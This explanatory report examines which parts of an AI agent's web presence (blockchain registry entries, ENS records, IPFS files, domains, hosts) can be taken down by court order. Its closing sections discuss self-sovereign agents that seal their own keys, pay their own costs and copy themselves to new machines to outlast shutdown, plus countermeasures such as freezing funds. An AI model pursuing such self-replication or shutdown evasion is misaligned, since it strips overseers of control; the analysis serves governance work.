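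Vasco Santos, who had worked on moderation at web3.storage, and a developer known as Bumblefudge went further in *Decentralize BadBits*, a funding proposal that criticized the existing process as opaque and too dependent on Protocol Labs. Under the proposal, a gateway that blocked a file would publish a signed receipt with the CID, the reason, the time and its own identity. Other operators could then decide whose receipts to trust, and for which blocking reasons.

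A signed accusation can still be false, because the signature only proves who made it. A careless operator could sign thousands of false receipts, and others might copy them without checking, particularly if their software did so by default. But a publisher would know whom to ask for a correction, and an operator who noticed many bad entries from one source could stop trusting that source and keep the rest of the list.

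Having several lists would also create more work. The working-group draft described the risk that a list's maintainer could go out of business while operators still believed the list protected them. It suggested that software warn operators when a list had gone too long without an update, and perhaps stop serving files until someone dealt with the problem.

Santos and Bumblefudge estimated that a specification and a basic prototype would cost $30,000. They named five services whose gateways might use it: Storacha, NFT.Storage, Pinata, Fleek, and the pair of gateways at ipfs.io and dweb.link. All but Pinata have since closed, begun winding down, or lost the team that ran their gateways.

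## Which parts of an AI agent's web presence can still be compelled?

An AI agent can publish its name and description on a blockchain, where no domain registry or hosting company can delete them. But those records usually list an ordinary https address, and the program that handles requests there runs on somebody's server. An order to the registry or the hosting company can therefore stop the agent from serving customers, even while its public descriptions all stay online.

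### How agents publish themselves

To use an agent, software needs a description of what the agent does and an address for requests. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets AI programs discover and use outside tools. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies give one another tasks. A2A puts an agent's description and address in an *agent card*, a small file at a fixed path on the agent's domain (/.well-known/agent-card.json), so anyone who knows the domain can find it. Whoever takes over the domain can replace the card.

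ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for a public register of agents. The first draft, *ERC-8004* (2025) by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, required every agent to have a domain with its card at that path. The register would list the domain without checking that the agent controlled it. The draft left that check to outside observers, and one participant in a forum thread also titled *ERC-8004* asked when anybody would make it.

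Later versions dropped the domain requirement. In a draft on Ethereum's proposals site, registering an agent creates a token, which is a blockchain entry with a number, an owner and a file address. The owner can sell the token, let someone else manage it or change the file address. The address leads to the agent registration file, which the RPC provider Alchemy says can be stored on IPFS, on an ordinary web server or in the blockchain entry.

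Here is how Tern, the invented customs agent, might appear. The ending .example stands in for an ordinary one such as .com.

```
Entry on Ethereum
  agent number   4127
  owner          the firm's account
  file address   ipfs://(CID of the file below)

Registration file, shortened
{
  "name": "Tern",
  "description": "Checks customs forms for small exporters",
  "services": [
    { "name": "MCP", "endpoint": "https://api.tern.example/mcp" },
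    { "name": "ENS", "endpoint": "tern.eth" }
  ]
}
```

A customer's software reads the entry from Ethereum, fetches the file from IPFS and checks it against the CID. None of these steps requires a domain registry or a web host. But to send a form, the software has to look up api.tern.example in the DNS, check a certificate and connect to a server, as a browser does when it opens a website.

Real entries are similar. Ethy AI, a trading agent registered on Ethereum, stores its whole registration file in its blockchain entry, but the file gives other agents an https address under ethyai.app.

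The draft describes every agent's identifier as "portable, censorship-resistant", which is fair as long as the claim covers only the identifier. It also calls the link between the entry and the file cryptographically assured, which is true if the address is a CID or the file is stored inside the entry. If the address begins with https, whoever controls the domain can replace the file with one that lists a different service address, without changing the entry on Ethereum.

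### ENS records for agents

An agent can also publish its service address directly in an ENS name. *ENSIP-26* (premm.eth and justghadi.eth, 2025), a draft ENS standard, proposes two kinds of record. One, called agent-context, holds a description of the agent in any format. The other holds an address for each protocol, so the owner of tern.eth could store https://api.tern.example/mcp under agent-endpoint[mcp]. A customer who knows the name could then find the service even if the registration file had disappeared.

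The proposal also allows IPFS addresses in these records, but its own examples for MCP and A2A are ordinary web addresses. An IPFS address can return a stored file, but it can't process a customs form and send back corrections.

Another draft deals with impostors. Anyone can register an agent and write tern.eth in its file, so customers need a way to tell whether the owner of tern.eth agrees. premm.eth, raffy.eth and colleagues (2025), in *ENSIP-25*, set out a check that runs from the register to the name:

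1. The customer's software reads the claimed ENS name, the agent's number and the register's address from the agent's entry.
2. It combines the number and the register's address into the label of a record.
3. It looks for a record with that label on the ENS name.
4. If the record has any content, the name's owner has confirmed the link. If not, the check fails.

The confirmation can remain after the owner who gave it loses the name. If a court made Tern's firm hand over tern.eth, the check would still succeed unless the new owner deleted the record. premm.eth and colleagues recommend that software take changes of ownership into account, but don't require it.

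Domains have a similar check. According to RNWY, a company that sells services for registered agents, an agent can prove that it controls its address by placing an optional file at a fixed path on its domain. This protects against impostors but not against court-ordered seizure, because whoever takes over the domain also controls that path. Newer proposals rely on domains too. For example, *agent-uri* (2026), a draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, would have each domain publish a list of its agents at a fixed path.

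### Static and live parts

Tern's page and registration file are static, so both can go on IPFS or Arweave.

An agent card is a static file that anyone can copy, but A2A software looks for it at one path on one domain. If the registry put that domain on hold, software that knew only that path would not find a copy on IPFS. The registration file avoids this problem because the entry on Ethereum can point to it wherever it is stored.

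The service is live, because each answer depends on the form a customer sends. It needs:

- a computer that is switched on and running the program, usually a rented one;
- a network address where customers' software can reach that computer;
- in most cases, a domain name and a certificate, because customers' software expects an encrypted connection to a named server.

Tern probably also needs an AI model, which another company may run. That company could close the firm's account without changing anything the public sees.

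The firm can run the same program on several servers in different countries, which protects it against losing one host. But those servers would normally share one domain name, which the registry could still disable.

### Where registered agents keep their files

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed count. They collected every ERC-8004 registration on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 until 13 May, and downloaded the registration files. BNB Smart Chain and Base are compatible with Ethereum's software and cheaper to use.

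| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| File inside the blockchain entry | About 29% | 81% | About 29% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

In total, about 97,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 56 percent, had their file inside the entry. No host or pinning service holds these files, so an order to one could not remove them. IPFS was rare on two of the three blockchains. On the third, Base, 5 percent of agents used it, while 27 percent had files on ordinary https servers.

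Most of the files that are hardest to remove don't list a service. On BNB Smart Chain, where four fifths of agents had their file in the entry, only one in 25 agents listed one. Across all three blockchains, roughly 12,000 agents, about 7 percent of the total, had a valid file that listed a service. The number of working agents may be lower, because Xiong and colleagues' categories depend on whether a file declares a service, not whether the service responds.

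The study also checked for working files at a fixed path on the agents' domains and found them for 1.9 percent of agents on Base, 1.2 percent on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain.

An earlier dataset allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of storage, though it includes very few IPFS addresses. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all registered within eight hours on launch day. By April, 2,144 of them had a file address: 1,990 on https, nine on IPFS and 145 of other kinds. Only 72 of the addresses returned a valid file, including all nine on IPFS and about 3 percent of those on https.

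Most of the https failures had nothing to do with takedowns. Typically the server returned an ordinary web page or an error page instead of the registration file, probably because nobody had ever put one there. Liu's later attempt to archive the 72 files offers a better comparison, though only ten came from IPFS, which is too few to prove much. All ten were still available, including one whose https address led to an IPFS gateway, while two of the 59 on ordinary web servers had disappeared.

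These counts sort addresses by type, so they don't show which companies run the servers. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) uses Liu's data to map agents' connections to service domains. But only 67 of the 10,000 agents had any service record, so the map can't show how much today's agents depend on particular hosts.

The register has grown since. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August, of which 20,922 (5.4 percent) listed an MCP service. Its figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than those Xiong and colleagues reported for May, although registrations had continued. Jin and colleagues took totals from a public interface, while Xiong and colleagues read the blockchain records directly, so the two sets of figures don't show a reliable trend.

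### Tern, part by part

Suppose Tern's firm has prepared for a seizure or takedown. The firm itself holds the key to tern.eth. Its page and registration file are on IPFS, with one copy at a pinning service and another on a node in the firm's office. The service runs on a rented server at api.tern.example.

| Part | Who can be compelled | What an order achieves | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, tern.eth | The firm; gateways | The firm changes or gives up the name, or a gateway stops serving it | If only gateways comply, the ENS entry and other ways of reading it |
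| Page | The pinning service; gateways; the firm | Some copies disappear, or one path to them closes | Copies on other nodes, at the same CID |
| Registration file | The same parties | New customers' software may fail to fetch the file | Other copies, the entry on Ethereum and the address in the ENS record |
| Service address | The domain's registry and registrar; the host; the firm | The address stops working or leads elsewhere, or the server goes off | After an order to the registry, the running program; after an order to the host, the domain name |
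| Blockchain access | RPC providers | A provider refuses to read records or pass on the firm's updates | The records, which other providers and private nodes can still read |

The firm is the easiest target because its keys and passwords control every part of the agent's web presence that it owns. A court that can compel the firm has little need to involve the other parties unless it wants to act quickly or without the firm's help.

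ENS's voters could also change what a lookup of tern.eth returns. The ERC-8004 register might be open to similar changes, since the standard defines what the register does but not whether anyone may later change its code. If a register has an administrator with that power, an authority could try to compel them too.

Some agents' owners don't hold their own entries. Xiong and colleagues found that one platform, UniAgent, kept 1,243 agents' tokens in a shared contract, and another, Olas, kept 605. A third, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents but transferred nearly all the tokens to other accounts. Where a platform keeps control of the tokens, an order to that one company could affect hundreds of agents. The blockchain shows which contract holds a token, but that alone doesn't prove the company can move it.

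Losing an RPC provider is the least serious problem in the table. Liu points out that any node with Ethereum's full history returns the same results for a given moment, so a customer who switches providers gets the same entry for Tern. However, many people wouldn't know how to switch.

### An order to the domain registry

Suppose a court orders the registry to put tern.example on hold. Within a day or two, customers' software can no longer find api.tern.example, and email to the firm's addresses fails. The program keeps running on its server but receives no forms to check. The page, the registration file and both sets of blockchain records are intact, but all still list an address that doesn't work.

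The firm can recover if nobody has ordered it not to:

1. It registers a domain under another ending, gets a certificate and directs the new name to the same server.
2. It puts the new address in the registration file. This gives the file a new CID, so the firm has to publish it on IPFS again.
3. It signs a transaction that changes the file address in the ERC-8004 entry.
4. It signs another that changes the service address in tern.eth's records.

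Software that reads either record before each job will find the service again without an announcement from the firm. These blockchain records give Tern an advantage over the Nicaraguan news site Confidencial, which had no such records when it lost its .ni name. However, customers whose software has stored the old address will see errors until somebody updates the address.

Few owners have shown that they would make these changes. Xiong and colleagues found that about 3 percent of owners on Base, 0.2 percent on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain had updated an entry or replied to a review more than a day after registering. Most of those agents probably never had a service to repair, so a firm with paying customers would presumably be more likely to make the changes.

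A transfer could do more damage than a hold. If the court transferred tern.example to an authority, that authority could get a valid certificate and run its own server at api.tern.example. The entry on Ethereum would then direct customers to the authority's server until the firm changed it. Their software would send customs forms, with names and invoices, to the authority, and might not detect the change unless it also checked for a signature that only Tern's key could produce. Only its owner and anyone the owner has authorized can correct the Ethereum entry.

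### An order to the pinning service

If a court instead orders the pinning service to drop Tern's page and registration file, existing customers notice nothing, because their software already has the service address and the server still responds.

New customers still get both files if the office node is online. If it isn't, the entry on Ethereum gives their software a CID that it can't fetch, and people who open tern.eth may see an error, though a gateway might still have a temporary copy. Software that reads the service address from tern.eth's own records needs neither file and connects as usual.

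Repairing this is easier than replacing a domain. The firm can make the old CIDs work again by adding the same files to another pinning service with the same settings, without changing any record or paying a transaction fee. If it had kept the registration file inside the blockchain entry, as most registered agents do, the order would have affected only the page.

The pinning service may also have to identify its customer. That would harm an anonymous operator but would matter little to Tern's firm, whose name is already on its contracts.

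### Keeping the whole description on the blockchain

ERC-8122 is a newer proposal that does away with the separate registration file. Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry* describes how each agent's details become a set of labelled fields on the blockchain:

```
name           Tern
description    Checks customs forms for small exporters
ens_name       tern.eth
service_type   mcp
service        https://api.tern.example/mcp
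```

Only the owner, or someone the owner has approved, can change a field. The order to the pinning service would again have affected only Tern's page. After the order to the domain registry, the firm could have changed the service field with one transaction, without publishing a new file or waiting for IPFS to distribute it.

This is a modest change for removal orders. ERC-8004 already allows the whole file to be stored in the entry, and more than half of the agents in the May count used that option. ERC-8122 makes this the rule and splits the file into fields that other blockchain programs can read one at a time.

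According to the proposal, agent information on such a register "cannot be taken down or altered by external parties". That is reasonable for the text in the fields, but the proposal defines the service field as an address outside the blockchain, and the program at that address is as exposed to takedown as before. The section on security considerations consists of the word "None", although an unalterable record might lead customers to a domain somebody else has seized.

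ERC-8122 would also let anyone create a register, such as a selected list of trading agents, whereas ERC-8004 has one on each blockchain. An agent refused by one register can join another. But customers have to know which registers to search, and most would probably rely on a website or marketplace that searches for them. A court could order the company running it to leave Tern out of its results, and people who had never heard of Tern would then be unlikely to find it.

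### Agents without an accountable operator

Everything so far assumes, as the law generally does, that there is a firm a court can find. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, under which organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Legal accountability doesn't help if the operator is unknown, has lost control of the agent or has abandoned it.

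Some developers have deliberately removed the operator's control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that create their own keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. Only the agent can sign with those keys, so if a court ordered the person who launched it to change its ENS records, that person couldn't comply. The agent could still change the records itself, whereas nobody can change the records of an ENS name whose owner has thrown away the key.

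People disagree about whether the remaining intermediaries could isolate an agent like this. One argument is that they could do so without identifying an operator, because customers reach the agent through a domain, its program runs on a rented machine, and its model may belong to another company. If those companies refused to serve it, the agent could keep its blockchain entry but could not work for the public. It would also struggle to replace a lost domain, because registrars require a registrant's name and contact details.

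Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, reject this as a general answer but accept much of it for the agents that exist today. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that earns enough to pay for its own operation and continues without human involvement. An agent that can pay its way but runs on a single host doesn't yet qualify, because switching off that host can disable it "irrespective of its balance", as they put it. Sealing the agent's key keeps it secret but doesn't keep the machine running, and if the agent has no copy elsewhere, the key may be lost with the machine.

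Their answer concerns agents that can rent a new machine and copy themselves to it before they lose the old one. Against those, they argue, central control affects "prevalence, not existence". It can make such agents rarer, but some will find a provider or a country where nobody stops them. What matters then is whether new copies start faster than companies shut them down. With invented numbers, starting from 100 copies and allowing 30 days:

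```
20% more start each day, 25% shut down:   100 × 0.95^30 ≈ 21 copies
20% more start each day, 15% shut down:   100 × 1.05^30 ≈ 432 copies
```

So the intermediaries can shrink the population without catching every copy, as long as they keep removing copies slightly faster than new ones appear. A small difference in how quickly hosting companies respond could decide whether the population shrinks or grows. The formula also supports Qu and colleagues' position in one respect, because removing most of the copies isn't enough. If the companies slow down after reducing 100 copies to 21, the number can rise again.

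Neither rate depends directly on web pages. An agent with a machine, a model and money in its wallet doesn't stop when a registry disables its domain or a pinning service drops its files. But losing its web presence can cut its income if it earns money by serving the public. Suppose an agent has $3,000, spends $50 a day, and earns only $10 a day once most customers can't find it:

```
days left = savings ÷ (daily costs − daily income)
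          = 3,000 ÷ (50 − 10)
          = 75 days
```

Isolation would stop this agent after two and a half months, unless it found other income or cheaper computing. An agent that earns its money by trading cryptocurrency wouldn't be affected by losing its page.

Small automated payments currently seem to bring in far too little to keep many agents running. Jin and colleagues measured 30 days of payments on the Base blockchain through x402, a system that lets programs pay for each request. They counted 84,314 sellers, who received $639,049 in total, or about $7.60 each on average. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about a dollar an hour to run an agent on one inexpensive model, which comes to $720 for 30 days of continuous work. The average seller would have to earn almost a hundred times as much from these payments to cover that cost. However, some sellers may have earned much more than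 the average, many may be ordinary companies, and agents can earn money in other ways.

Existing partly independent agents have also relied heavily on particular platforms. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* gives the example of Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their costs and create successors. Some of its agents survived and others died out. Qu and colleagues observe that most such systems depend on one source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies, which leaves them exposed when a platform changes its rules. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent.

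For now, the argument for isolation fits the evidence better, because known agents still rely on companies that can cut them off. But it depends on agents being poor and tied to particular hosts, and both could change. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects, but models have improved so much since then that the figure is a weak reason to expect agents to stay unprofitable. Their claim about existence is also hard to refute, since a single surviving copy would make it true.

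If an agent can outlast the loss of its pages, authorities need to act on its money and computing power instead. Qu and colleagues suggest powers to freeze or seize an agent's funds and monitoring for unusual patterns of automated server rental. Under their proposal, people who materially help deploy such an agent or benefit from its deployment would also remain liable, especially when required safeguards are missing. Freezing funds can be practical even though no one can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself. The x402 payments in Jin and colleagues' study were in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar and whose American issuer, Circle, can freeze the tokens at a given address. An agent that holds ether, Ethereum's own currency, avoids that risk but still needs a company willing to rent it a machine.
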